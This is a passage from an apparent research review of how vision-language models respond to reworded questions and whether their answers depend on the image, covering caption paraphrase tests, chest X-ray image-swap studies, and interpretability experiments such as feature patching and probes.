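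Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, looked at image search, where CLIP ranks images for one caption. They compared the top 100 images for different phrasings:

| Change to the caption | Share of the top 100 images in common |
|---|---|
| "an image of" to "a picture of" | 89% |
| "an image of" removed | 79% |
| Age, gender or other attribute replaced by a synonym | 63–74% |
| Whole caption reworded by a language model | 64% |

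Even switching between "image" and "picture" replaced about 11 of the 100 images, and dropping the phrase replaced 21. Schlegel and colleagues still call CLIP robust to changes at the start of a caption. They acknowledge that the larger changes caused by synonyms may partly reflect real differences in meaning.

Their other main finding, that the complete rankings have almost nothing in common, is doubtful. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.04 for every change, and no higher for a one-word change to the prefix than for a complete rewording. Two captions that share 89 of their top 100 images and 93% of their top 1,000 should rank the other images in a similar order. One possible cause is that the calculation correlated the two ordered lists of image identifiers instead of the images' ranks, which gives a figure near zero even when the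 orders are similar. The overlap figures don't depend on this calculation.

### Two true captions and one false one

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) pairs each image with two true captions in different words and a false caption that closely resembles one of them. For an image of boats near a tractor, the true captions are "A tractor and two boats beside the water" and "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water", and the false one is "A tractor and two boats far from the water". A model passes only if it scores both true captions above the false one, which would happen a third of the time with random scores.

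| How the false caption was made | CLIP | People |
|---|---|---|
| One object replaced | 87% | 100% |
| One attribute replaced | 66% | 100% |
| One relation replaced | 56% | 100% |
| Two attributes swapped | 45% | 97% |
| Two objects swapped | 45% | 100% |

The human figures come from four graduate students who each judged 150 items. Their task was slightly different, since they had to pick out the false caption, but the gap between humans and models is too wide for this to matter much.

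An older version of the dataset has only the first true caption, so comparing the two versions shows how much a model's success depends on wording. When the false caption had a replaced relation, CLIP passed the old test on 70% of images and the new one on 56%. On the 14% where it passed only the old test, it preferred the first true caption to the false one but did not prefer the second, which says the same thing in other words. XVLM-4M, which beat CLIP on swapped objects in the old test, fell from 65% to 31%, about what random scores would get. More than half of its successes on the old test depended on how the true caption was phrased.

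Dumpala and colleagues trace much of the weakness to the text encoder. When they compared the captions without the image, CLIP placed the two true captions closer to each other than to the false one on only 20% of items with swapped objects. Larger CLIP-style models trained on 2 billion image-text pairs did better on most kinds of edit but still scored only about 46% on swapped objects.

In *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers gave these items to generative models and asked which of three captions doesn't match the image. With the same instruction, BakLLaVA, an open model, got 40% of the swapped-object items right when the false caption came first and 68% when it came last. GPT-4o's accuracy varied less with caption order. Two paraphrased instructions gave accuracies within 9 points of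 each other for every kind of edit and order of captions. Removing the option "none" raised accuracy by as much as 21 points, but that changes the task. These accuracies don't show how many individual answers changed.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Most of the models above are now two or three years old. A search found no tests of named, general-purpose VLMs released in 2026 that used checked paraphrases of questions about images. The closest evidence comes from robotics and a test of perspective-taking.

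A VLM can judge a robot by watching it work and scoring its progress towards a stated goal. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested whether rewording the goal changes the score, using 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 verified paraphrases of their goals, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases change single words, some change the sentence structure, and some switch between describing an action and describing its result. Rewording the goal could change the verdict on the same recording from failure to success. This instability was widespread in both commercial and open models and grew as the paraphrases differed more from the original. It didn't reliably shrink in larger models or in models that reason before answering.

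This is the strongest recent evidence that wording matters when the image input stays fixed, and it qualifies the finding that larger models in a family do better. However, the paraphrases may not all be equivalent to the original instructions. A description of a result can omit how the robot should achieve it, so a robot that pushes a cup into place might satisfy "the cup is on the mat" but not "lift the cup onto the mat". Such differences become more likely as a paraphrase departs further from the original.

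Models that control robots show a similar weakness. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that GR00T-N1.7 completed 74% of its tasks with paraphrased instructions, about 24 percentage points fewer than with the originals. A second set of altered instructions in the study gave results that disagree with those of the first. A single score for robustness to language would therefore depend heavily on how the testers reworded the instructions, as it does for questions about pictures.

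*Tinted Frames* (2026) tested three question-answering models from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V, by recasting open questions as yes/no or multiple-choice questions. The study kept only the questions that a model had first answered correctly, and each model then got more than 15% of them wrong on GQA, a set of questions about everyday images. Because the models had already answered correctly, the study attributes the loss to the form of the question. But the figure overstates the net harm, because the test counts random changes from right to wrong and cannot count changes from wrong to right. In pathology, *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* reports that about 25% of answers changed when both the question and its framing were reworded. SlideChat, the steadiest of the four systems tested, changed about as many when only the framing sentence varied.

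In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the newest general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Each picture shows numbered blocks on a table, with a person called the director on the far side. A partition hides the largest block from the director, who says "move the largest block". The model first states which blocks the director can see, then answers "Which number will you move?" The intended answer is the number of the largest block the director can see.

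Six GPT models often chose a block hidden from the director. Changing the last question to "Which number does the director want you to move?" cut those choices by 12 to 76 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model tested, chose the hidden block in at most 4 of 800 replies under any wording. The new question isn't a strict paraphrase, because it makes clear whose view counts. After the prompt was changed to say that the director neither knows about nor refers to hidden blocks, fewer than 1% of replies gave a correct report but still chose the hidden block. Most of the sensitivity to wording looks like a reasonable response to an ambiguous request.

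One control in the study doesn't fit that account. Guo and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence, "The picture was drawn by a computer program written for this task." This made replies that combined a correct report with the hidden block 13 points less common for GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest GPT-6 model, but had no detectable effect on GPT-5.6 Luna. At least one current model is therefore affected by text that shouldn't matter, but a test with a single irrelevant sentence is weak evidence of how current models handle paraphrases in general.

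### How far this supports shallow understanding

The results on antonyms and paired captions are hard to explain if models mostly follow meaning and make mistakes only because of formats. In both tests, older VLMs often rated a true statement in unfamiliar words below a false one in familiar words, or didn't reverse their answer when the question was reversed. Neither test depends on parsing long replies, and the contrastive models don't write replies at all.

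If shallow understanding causes both failures, a model should be more likely to miss an antonym on the items where a rewording changes its answer. None of these studies reports that comparison. Dataset averages can't supply it, because a hard image could make both answers unreliable regardless of how the model understood the words. Schmalfuss and colleagues have released their prompts, so a tester could run one model on an original question, a rewording and an antonym for each image, then compare the items where the rewording changes the answer with those where it doesn't. The tester could make this comparison separately for images the model usually reads correctly.

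## Do stable answers depend on the image?

To find out whether a stable answer comes from the image, the tester has to change the image and keep the question the same. Rewording the question can't show this because it changes only the text.

### Removing, blanking and swapping the image

A tester can remove the image, so that the model receives only the question. Blanking means sending a plain grey, white or black picture, which gives the model its usual number of image tokens but nothing to see. Swapping means sending a different image, usually another patient's scan. Let $f(x,q)$ be the answer to question $q$ about image $x$, $\varnothing$ a missing or blank image, and $x'$ a different image. The usual scores are

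$$\text{text-only agreement} = \text{share of items with } f(x,q) = f(\varnothing,q)$$

$$\text{swap sensitivity} = \text{share of items with } f(x,q) \neq f(x',q)$$

If an answer changes in one of these tests, the image affected it. If it stays the same, the model may still have used the image, because its default answer without one can happen to be correct.

The default also depends on what replaces the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight openly available systems, five of them VLMs, 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. With no image, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-32B repeated 64.3% of its correct answers about whether a finding was present. When it received random noise or a photograph of a cat instead, it always answered no and repeated at most 41.3% of them. About 36%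 of its correct answers would therefore count as image-reliant if the image were removed, and at least 59% if it were replaced. Another model, Gemma-4-26B, responded to most of the cat photographs with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

Swapping avoids this problem because the model still receives an X-ray. But if the new patient has the same condition, the answer should stay the same. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore swapped each X-ray twice, once for an X-ray with the same correct answer and once for one with the opposite answer. The table shows how many of each model's originally correct answers changed.

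| Model | Changed, opposite correct answer | Changed, same correct answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The difference for Gemma is slightly off because it covers only cases that count under both swaps. Three of the models clearly used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers after a swap that made those answers wrong. Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed. With a random swap, its measured sensitivity would have been roughly 14%, which looks like weak image use. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question.

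If a model changes its answer when an X-ray is swapped for one with the opposite correct answer, that doesn't prove it detected the finding itself. X-rays of sick patients also tend to show tubes and other conditions, and the model may be responding to those.

The text that comes with an image also affects how much a model's answers depend on the image. For *Modalens* (2026), Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues put 14 yes/no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-ray cases to MedGemma-27B, with and without the radiologist's written report in the prompt. Swapping the X-ray changed 20.94% of answers without the report but only 4.26% with it. Most swaps used another X-ray of the same patient, and only about a fifth changed the label for the finding in question, so neither figure should be near 100%. The drop still shows that a model can respond to an image in one prompt and mostly disregard it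 in another.

The image can also affect a model's scores without changing its answer. In an earlier run with the report and a slightly different prompt, swapping the image changed only 4.7% of answers but moved the decision margin by more than 0.5 on 32.2% of questions. The effect was seldom large enough to override the text.

### Do the most stable models use the image least?

Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that stability and image use may conflict. In *PSF-Med*, they report flip rates from 3% to 37% across nine models. The lowest rate is from a version of MedGemma-4B that they trained to be more stable. The table covers the unmodified medical models.

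| Model | Boston X-rays | Valencia X-rays | Hanoi X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9% | Left out, too many yes answers | 12.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 11.5% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| CheXOne | 13.3% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| RadFM | 36.8% | 27.0% | Not reported |

On the 500 hardest questions, the general-purpose model Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on 22.8% of the Boston paraphrases, slightly more than GPT-5-mini.

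Sadanandan and Behzadan also ran image tests on three models, using 2,499 Boston questions about whether a finding is present. They call one of these tests "text-only", although the model received a blank image.

| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with a blank image | Changed answer after a random swap | Flip rate with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% | 15.2% |
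| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% | 44.3% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% | 29.3% |

The two MedGemma models fit a trade-off. The larger one flipped half as often, and its answers depended less on the X-ray by both tests. A blank image left 85.0% of its answers unchanged, so the real X-rays can't have raised its accuracy on these questions by more than 15 points. CheXagent, another chest X-ray model, doesn't fit. It flipped most often, so under a trade-off it should rely on the image most, but MedGemma-4B relied on the image more.

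It is also unclear which of the two MedGemma models is more stable. The 27B model is more stable on these 2,499 questions, but it flips more often than the 4B model on the Boston pairs left after filtering (10.6% against 6.7%), and also in Valencia. The two tables count flips differently and use different questions, and the filtered set has no matching image tests. If the 27B model is actually less stable, these two models no longer support a trade-off.

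Replacing the X-ray with a blank image more than doubled MedGemma-4B's flip rate and raised MedGemma-27B's from 9.4% to 15.2%. The X-ray seems to have steadied both models' answers, which suggests that their stability didn't come entirely from the text. Part of the increase may instead come from how unusual a blank X-ray is. CheXagent's flip rate barely changed, so its sensitivity to wording has little to do with what the image shows.

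*PSF-Med* also compares flipped and stable answers within a model, using 200 Valencia X-rays on which radiologists had marked the area that shows the finding. When the answer flipped, the share of the model's attention on that area was 41% lower than when the answer held. The paper acknowledges that attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a network uses.

### Sorting answers into four cells

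In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan classify each answer by both its stability and its reliance on the image. An answer is stable if it stays the same across all five paraphrases of the question, and image-reliant if it changes when they remove the image.

| | Changes without the image | Same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Ideal | Dangerous |
| **Unstable** | Fragile | Worst |

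For the two models they tested without further training, the counts were:

| Model and X-rays | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst | Any-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, Boston | 31 | 13 | 25 | 29 | 42.9% |
| MedGemma-4B, Valencia | 80 | 412 | 78 | 291 | 81.7% |
| LLaVA-Rad, Boston | 3 | 13 | 51 | 11 | 30.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad, Valencia | 0 | 5 | 721 | 6 | 1.5% |

LLaVA-Rad on the Valencia X-rays is the extreme case, with 1.5% flips and 98.5% of items "dangerous". Judged by flip rate alone, it would be the best model in the study. Its accuracy is about 83%, but always answering yes would score 81% on these questions. Removing the image shifted its yes and no probabilities on nearly every item, but not far enough to change the answer.

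Further tests support the sorting. When Sadanandan and Behzadan swapped in random images, answers in the dangerous cell stayed the same 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 26% to 77% for the ideal cell. Confidence scores wouldn't have caught the dangerous answers, because the models tended to be more confident in them than in the fragile ones. Similarly, Lotfinia and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B's confidence averaged 94% for correct answers that stayed the same when the marked area of the X-ray was covered, and 82% for correct answers that changed.

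The broader claim that more stable models are more dangerous rests on a correlation of −0.89 between the flip rate and the dangerous share across ten combinations of five model versions and two sets of X-rays. This evidence is weaker than it looks for several reasons.

The Valencia items came from a bank of flip cases, which inflates MedGemma-4B's flip rate there and widens the range of values over which the correlation is computed. The 1.5% for LLaVA-Rad is also hard to reconcile with *PSF-Med*, whose appendix gives the same model an any-flip rate of 58.2% on Valencia X-rays. The two papers use different questions and different ways of reading the answers, and either difference could explain the gap.

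Part of the correlation is arithmetic. Only stable answers can be dangerous, so the dangerous share $D$ can't exceed 1 minus the any-flip rate $F$. If $d$ is the share of stable answers that stay the same without the image, then

$$D = (1-F)\,d$$

If $d$ were identical for every model, $D$ and $F$ would have a correlation of exactly −1, even though stable models would be no more likely than unstable ones to ignore the image. The correlation between $F$ and $d$ is the informative one. Calculated from the published counts, it is −0.57, and it weakens to −0.36 without MedGemma-4B on the Valencia bank. Neither figure is strong evidence of a general trade-off, because there are only ten points and three of the five model versions were tuned for stability.

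On the Boston questions, removing the image changed 31 of MedGemma-4B's 56 stable answers (55%) but only 13 of its 42 unstable ones (31%). For LLaVA-Rad, it changed 3 of 54 stable answers (6%) and 13 of 24 unstable ones (54%), the pattern Sadanandan and Behzadan warn about. The relationship between stability and image use seems to vary by model.

They also report what they call an accuracy trap: on the Valencia X-rays, 96.2% of MedGemma-4B's dangerous answers were correct, but only 6.2% of its ideal ones were. This follows largely from the definitions. A correct answer counts as dangerous if the model gives the same answer without the X-ray, even if it read the X-ray carefully. When removing the image changes the answer to a yes/no question, exactly one of the two answers is right. MedGemma-4B was right on 5 of the 80 ideal items, so without the X-ray it would have been right on the other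 75.

The same calculation over all four cells shows that this set of questions is unusual. MedGemma-4B scored 42.3% with the X-rays and would have scored about 98% without them. Always answering yes would score only 81%, so the wording of the questions must also reveal many of the no answers. On such a set, any answer that differs from the text-only answer is almost certainly wrong. The X-rays did mislead the model on these items, which is a real fault. But the items came from a bank of hard cases, so the gap between 96.2% and 6.2% is weak evidence of how accurate image-based answers are elsewhere.

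### Answering well without seeing anything

Pathology questions can also give away their answers, as those in the X-ray collection did. SlideChat, the pathology model that scored about 75% on 1,227 multiple-choice questions with or without the tissue slide, did about equally well when Zhang and colleagues gave it another patient's slide, even on questions about a tumour's grade or stage.

SlideChat's language model, before its developers trained it for pathology, scored 43.52% on the same questions without slides. Always choosing the most common answer letter would have scored 40.7%. SlideChat, also without slides, scored about 31 points higher than the original model, a gain that Zhang and colleagues attribute to regularities in its training data. A tester who used the original model as the text-only baseline would have wrongly credited those points to the slides.

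SlideChat was also the most stable of the four systems under rewording, but moving the options to different positions lowered its accuracy. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above", it scored below the most-common-letter baseline. It seems to have learned which answers usually go with which questions.

A model can be equally accurate with and without the slide and still give different answers. By the earlier formula for flip rates, two runs that score 74.82% and 74.41% could disagree on up to 51% of multiple-choice items. Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy gap but not the share of answers that changed, so their result shows that SlideChat scores about as well without the slide, not that the slide never changes an answer. A model can also show no gap because it does badly in both conditions. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) finds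 no measurable loss of accuracy without the image for four small systems on 400 medical questions, and attributes this to the questions being very hard to answer from text.

The largest models of late 2025 could also do well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos. They then repeated the questions without the images and videos, and without telling the models they were missing. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and often described a picture that wasn't there. When asked to read a licence plate without a photograph, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas plate and gave a number for it.

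The 70% to 80% includes questions the models would have answered correctly by chance. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of five-option medical questions, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and 43.9% without them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Subtracting 20 points from each score to account for random guessing lowers the share to about 52%, which is still large for a model answering without the images.

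Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every large commercial model they compared it with and scored over 10% higher on average than radiologists who had the X-rays. This result reflects the benchmark more than it reflects radiology, since the model could learn from its training questions how ReXVQA's answers are distributed. Lotfinia and colleagues found a simpler case of the same effect. On 80 X-rays that all showed the finding in question, LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answered yes, scored 100%, while three radiologists scored 59% to 81%. On a balanced set of 200, the two radiologists who took part scored 86% and 82%, and no system exceeded 73%.

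Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 answered questions without their images more accurately when it assumed an image was there than when it was told the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. This held on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, assuming an image gave higher accuracy in 23 subject areas and lower accuracy in 5. They suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from what the question states, while a model that assumes an image also draws on hidden patterns in how such questions are written.

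Training offers a likely explanation for those patterns. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show that the usual training objective barely penalises a model for ignoring images when the question makes the answer predictable. The best possible model that ignores the image loses to the best possible model that uses it by only

$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V)$$

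where $H(A \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $A$ given the question $Q$, and $H(A \mid Q,V)$ is what remains after seeing the image $V$. Suppose the image always settles the answer to a yes/no question. If the answer is yes for half of the training images, a model that reads them saves 1 bit of loss per question. If it is yes for 90%, the saving is 0.47 bits, and for 99% it is 0.08 bits.

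The training data also contain no examples of missing images, so the model never learns what to do without one. Ahmed and colleagues argue that it then answers about the image that usually goes with such a question. People tend to ask about images that show something notable, so the image the model assumes often does too. Saying that the image is missing makes the prompt less like those the model was trained on, which would explain why open guessing scored lower. Asadi and colleagues didn't test this explanation inside the model, and their guessing prompt also asked GPT-5.1 to write a reason for its choice, which could have affected the score. The safest text-only baseline removes only the image and leaves the prompt unchanged.

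Rewording a question can also change whether a model relies on the image. For *Mirage Probes* (2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write four light paraphrases of each question and ran every version with and without the image. For some questions, the model being tested gave nearly the same reply to one wording with or without the image, but when it got another wording without the image, it said it couldn't see one. Matching replies are only a rough sign that a model ignored the image, but these cases mean that the result of an image test on one wording may not hold for another.

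### Reading a stability score beside an image test

A model's flip rate does not show whether it uses the image unless image use is tested separately. In the blank-image study, MedGemma-4B flipped more often than MedGemma-27B but relied more on the X-ray.

If a stable answer changes when the image is removed, it must have depended on the image, though it may still be wrong. If the answer stays the same, the test is inconclusive, because the model may have used the image and reached the same answer it gives by default. Describing such answers as "not shown to use the image" would be more accurate than calling them dangerous.

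Pairing each question with two images that have opposite answers settles most of the undecided cases. NaturalBench is built this way, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' results on it allow a rough estimate for everyday photographs. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both images in a pair, so it can be right at most half the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 85% of the items where rewording never changed its answer. At most about 30% of these stable answers can have come from the text alone, and that would require every image-based answer to be correct. This shows that stable answers can depend heavily on the image, though the result is for a 2025 model on photographs chosen so that text-only answers fail, and it may not carry over to X-rays.

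None of these studies combines checked paraphrases with opposite-answer images on medical questions. A tester could do so by asking each question about both images, in its original wording and in $K$ paraphrases, and counting an item as passed only if all $2(K+1)$ answers are right. A model that always answers yes would pass no items. With two paraphrases, an item requires six correct answers, so a model that picked yes or no at random each time would pass about 1 in 64.

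## Is the right answer still inside the model when wording changes the output?

When rewording a question changes a model's answer, the outputs alone don't show whether the model misread one version or worked out the right answer and then failed to give it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to examine the network's internal computations. If the right answer is present under both wordings but gets lost in the last steps, the model is failing to turn what it knows into a reply. If rewording changes what the network works out in the first place, there is a stronger case that its understanding is shallow.

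The language model inside a VLM is a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a vector, called its hidden state. In many VLMs the image tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Rewording the question therefore can't change the hidden states of the image tokens, only how later tokens use them. Finding the image content intact inside a model doesn't show that the right answer is there too, because the model could still have misunderstood the question.

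### A feature that tracks how a question is framed

Sadanandan and Behzadan looked inside MedGemma-4B with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{w}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The strength is zero for nearly all features, so a researcher can examine the few active ones one by one. This autoencoder comes from a set that Google trained on its general-purpose Gemma models. It has 16,384 features, of which about 77 are active on a typical token.

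The researchers collected 158 flips on Boston X-rays in which the two questions had very similar embeddings and both replies parsed cleanly. For each pair, they compared the features at layer 17 of 34, at the last token of the prompt. Feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most. To find out what it responds to, they varied the phrasing:

| Question | Strength of feature 3818 |
|---|---|
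| "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" | 342 |
| "Is cardiomegaly present?" | 312 |
| "Any evidence of X here?" | 68 |
| "Big heart?" | 23 |

The feature seems to track formal style rather than the word "evidence", which appears in both a high-scoring and a low-scoring question. MedGemma leaned towards no when the feature was strong and towards yes when it was weak.

A correlation like this can't show that the feature causes flips, so Sadanandan and Behzadan used causal patching. In causal patching, a researcher overwrites part of a model's hidden state during one run with values from another run and checks whether the output changes. They ran the reworded question and undid only the change in feature 3818:

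$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{para}} - (f_{\text{para}} - f_{\text{orig}})\,\mathbf{w}_{3818}$$

On average, this moved the yes-minus-no margin 44.8% of the way back to its value under the original question, a shift of 1.31. The answer returned to the original in 23 of the 158 cases (15%). The same operation moved the margin by only 0.03 in 158 pairs whose answers had not flipped.

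They also tried clamping, which sets the feature to zero for every question. On 4,407 Boston questions, the flip rate fell 31%, from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Agreement with the answers to a blank image dropped by about 3 points, so the model didn't become more stable by ignoring the X-rays. Clamping an equally strong feature with no link to flips left the rate almost unchanged, at 15.4%. On the Valencia X-rays, clamping feature 3818 cut flips by 20%.

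Most of the instability is still unexplained. Over two thirds of the flips remained after clamping, and 135 of the 158 collected flips remained after patching. In 43 cases, patching restored less than a quarter of the margin, mostly because the feature had hardly changed between the two wordings. Clamping helped most with changes of framing, where flips fell from 28.4% to 17.6%, and least with synonyms, where they fell from 7.2% to 5.8%. Clamping any one of four other features also cut flips by at least 18%. These results come from one layer of one small model.

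Even the explained part doesn't show that the model had the right answer inside it. Patching moves the model back towards its answer to the original question, whether or not that answer was right. If the feature had been hiding right answers, clamping it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell slightly. The feature might also reflect a sensible distinction, since a person who asks for "radiographic evidence" may want a stricter standard than one who asks "Can you see". But sometimes the more formal wording gets the yes. MedGemma answered no to "Does this show atelectasis?" and yes to "Is there evidence of lung collapse?", although the two terms don't mean quite the same thing.

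Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested a fix that needs no access to the model's internals. A program rewrote each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", which cut flips by only 21%. That figure reflects the program's dictionary more than the model. Two questions rewritten into the same sentence should get the same answer, so most of the remaining flips probably come from wordings that the program failed to recognise (it left 12% of questions unchanged) or matched to different findings.

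### Seeing blue and answering yellow

The clearest evidence that a right answer can get lost comes from *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, which tested ten VLMs on 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. Each picture supports one answer ("blue") and the language prior supports another ("yellow"). The seven smaller models answered according to the image on 58% to 96% of the pictures.

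The study trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the colour from a model's hidden states. By the middle layers, the probes could separate the colours almost perfectly. In the early layers, they were about equally confident on pictures where the model answered correctly and on pictures where it gave the usual colour. Among the seven models, those with a wider gap between the two colours' scores in the final layer gave the colour shown in the image more often (rank correlation 0.85). How strongly a model's hidden states encoded the altered colour had no clear relation to its success (0.20).

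A trained probe can find the colour in a model's hidden states, but the model may not use that information. Patching is a more direct test of whether it does. When the study replaced the hidden states of all tokens with those from a picture of a normal yellow banana, 60% to 84% of answers switched from the image's colour to the usual one. Replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. In these models, the image tokens carried the information that decided the answer.

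The study of these conflicts between image and prior also tested rewordings of its colour question. The smaller models mostly preferred the same colour across eight phrasings, while the larger models varied more. Qwen2-VL-72B preferred the same colour as under the original phrasing 93% of the time, but InternVL2-26B did so 80% of the time. InternVL2-26B followed the image on 55% to 57% of samples when the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe", compared with more than 76% under the other phrasings. Since all eight questions ask for the same colour, this fits a model that registers the colour in the image but sometimes answers from its prior because of the wording.

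The size questions fit that account less well. Agreement on them fell to near chance when "smaller" replaced "larger", so the model seems to have trouble handling the question, even if the image content is intact.

### Two routes from image to answer

Rewording could also change the path that visual information takes through the network. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, traced that path, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model from 2025. They asked the model the same question about two images with different answers, then patched hidden states from one run into the other. If patching the image tokens changes the answer, the final token gets visual information directly from them. If patching the text tokens changes it, the question's tokens have already absorbed that information and the final token gets it from them.

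The model named objects by reading the image directly and used the text tokens to answer questions about where one object was relative to another. When asked where a single object was in the image, it read the image directly for simple drawings and used the text tokens for photographs.

Paraphrasing the question left the main route unchanged. For example, the information went through the text with both "Where is the {A} in relation to the {B}?" and "State the position of the {A} relative to the {B}." But on drawings, rewording raised the share of answers that followed the image tokens instead from 2.0% to 13.5%.

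Changing the answer format had a larger effect. When the prompt listed the allowed answers ("Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle") instead of asking for a single word, object naming shifted towards the text route. Accuracy on the drawings was 100% with both prompts, so a model can process two prompts quite differently and still answer both correctly. A change in internal processing is therefore not in itself a sign of poor understanding. However, the patching experiments included only pairs of images that the model had answered correctly, so they don't show what happens inside the model when an answer changes.

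Salazar and colleagues also found that one route can substitute for the other. Preventing the final token from reading the image tokens hardly affected accuracy, even on tasks where the model normally uses the direct route. Experiments that disable part of a model can therefore show what the model is able to do without showing what it normally does.

Attention, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier one, is weak evidence of whether a model found the answer in the image, partly because a model may be able to answer without its final token attending to the image at all. The 41% drop in attention to the marked area in *PSF-Med*'s cases where rewording flipped the answer therefore doesn't prove that MedGemma-4B missed the finding.

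The scores are also low. *PSF-Med*'s appendix defines them as the share of the marked area that falls within the tenth of the image receiving the most attention. They were 14.2% for stable answers and 8.4% for flips. A tenth of the image chosen at random would cover 10% of the marked area on average, so both groups are close to chance. The two groups also contain different X-rays. A faint finding could lower attention and make the answer unstable without one causing the other. A better comparison would measure attention on the same X-ray under both wordings.

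### Right answers that the readout misses

Sometimes the right answer is easy to recover, and only the tester's scoring method hides it. Salazar and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-4B 400 drawings with a shape at the top, bottom, left or right, and asked for the shape's position in a single word. The model's top choice was "center" on 184 of them, an understandable answer because a shape at the top, for example, was also centred from left to right. When the researchers compared only the scores for the four allowed words, the right one came first on all 400. Counting only the model's top choice would have put accuracy at 54%.

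The same problem affects larger tests. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort 31,250 photographs by choosing from 1,000 class names listed in the prompt. Some replies named something that wasn't on the list. The researchers first counted these replies as wrong, then matched each one to the listed name with the most similar embedding. The accuracy figures use labels the researchers had corrected by hand.

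| Model | Replies not on the list | Accuracy, such replies wrong | Accuracy after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.9% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.5% | 71.4% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 26.8% | 52.8% | 62.8% |

Matching raised LLaVA-OneVision's score by 10 points but helped the other models little. Only about a third of the unlisted replies from GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 were correct after matching, so most weren't correct answers in unexpected words.

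Changing the required format can lower accuracy more than unlisted replies do. On a subset of 625 photographs, Kisel and colleagues asked for the number of the class instead of its name. Qwen3-VL's accuracy dropped from 72.2% to 57.3%. Every reply was a valid number, so better parsing can't recover the lost accuracy. The model could identify the object but often failed to give the matching number. Millière and Rathkopf want testers to separate this kind of extra demand from the ability under test. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by only about 4 points.

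Readout can also hide instability. Sadanandan and Behzadan discarded unclear replies, many of which were hedges such as "possibly". They report in an appendix that the discarded share reached 14.6% for RadFM on the Valencia X-rays. Paraphrases that change the framing flip answers most often, and they also produced more discarded replies than synonyms did (6.8% against 4.2%). A model that goes from "no" to "possibly" has changed its answer, but the flip rate doesn't count that change.

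### The order of labels and images

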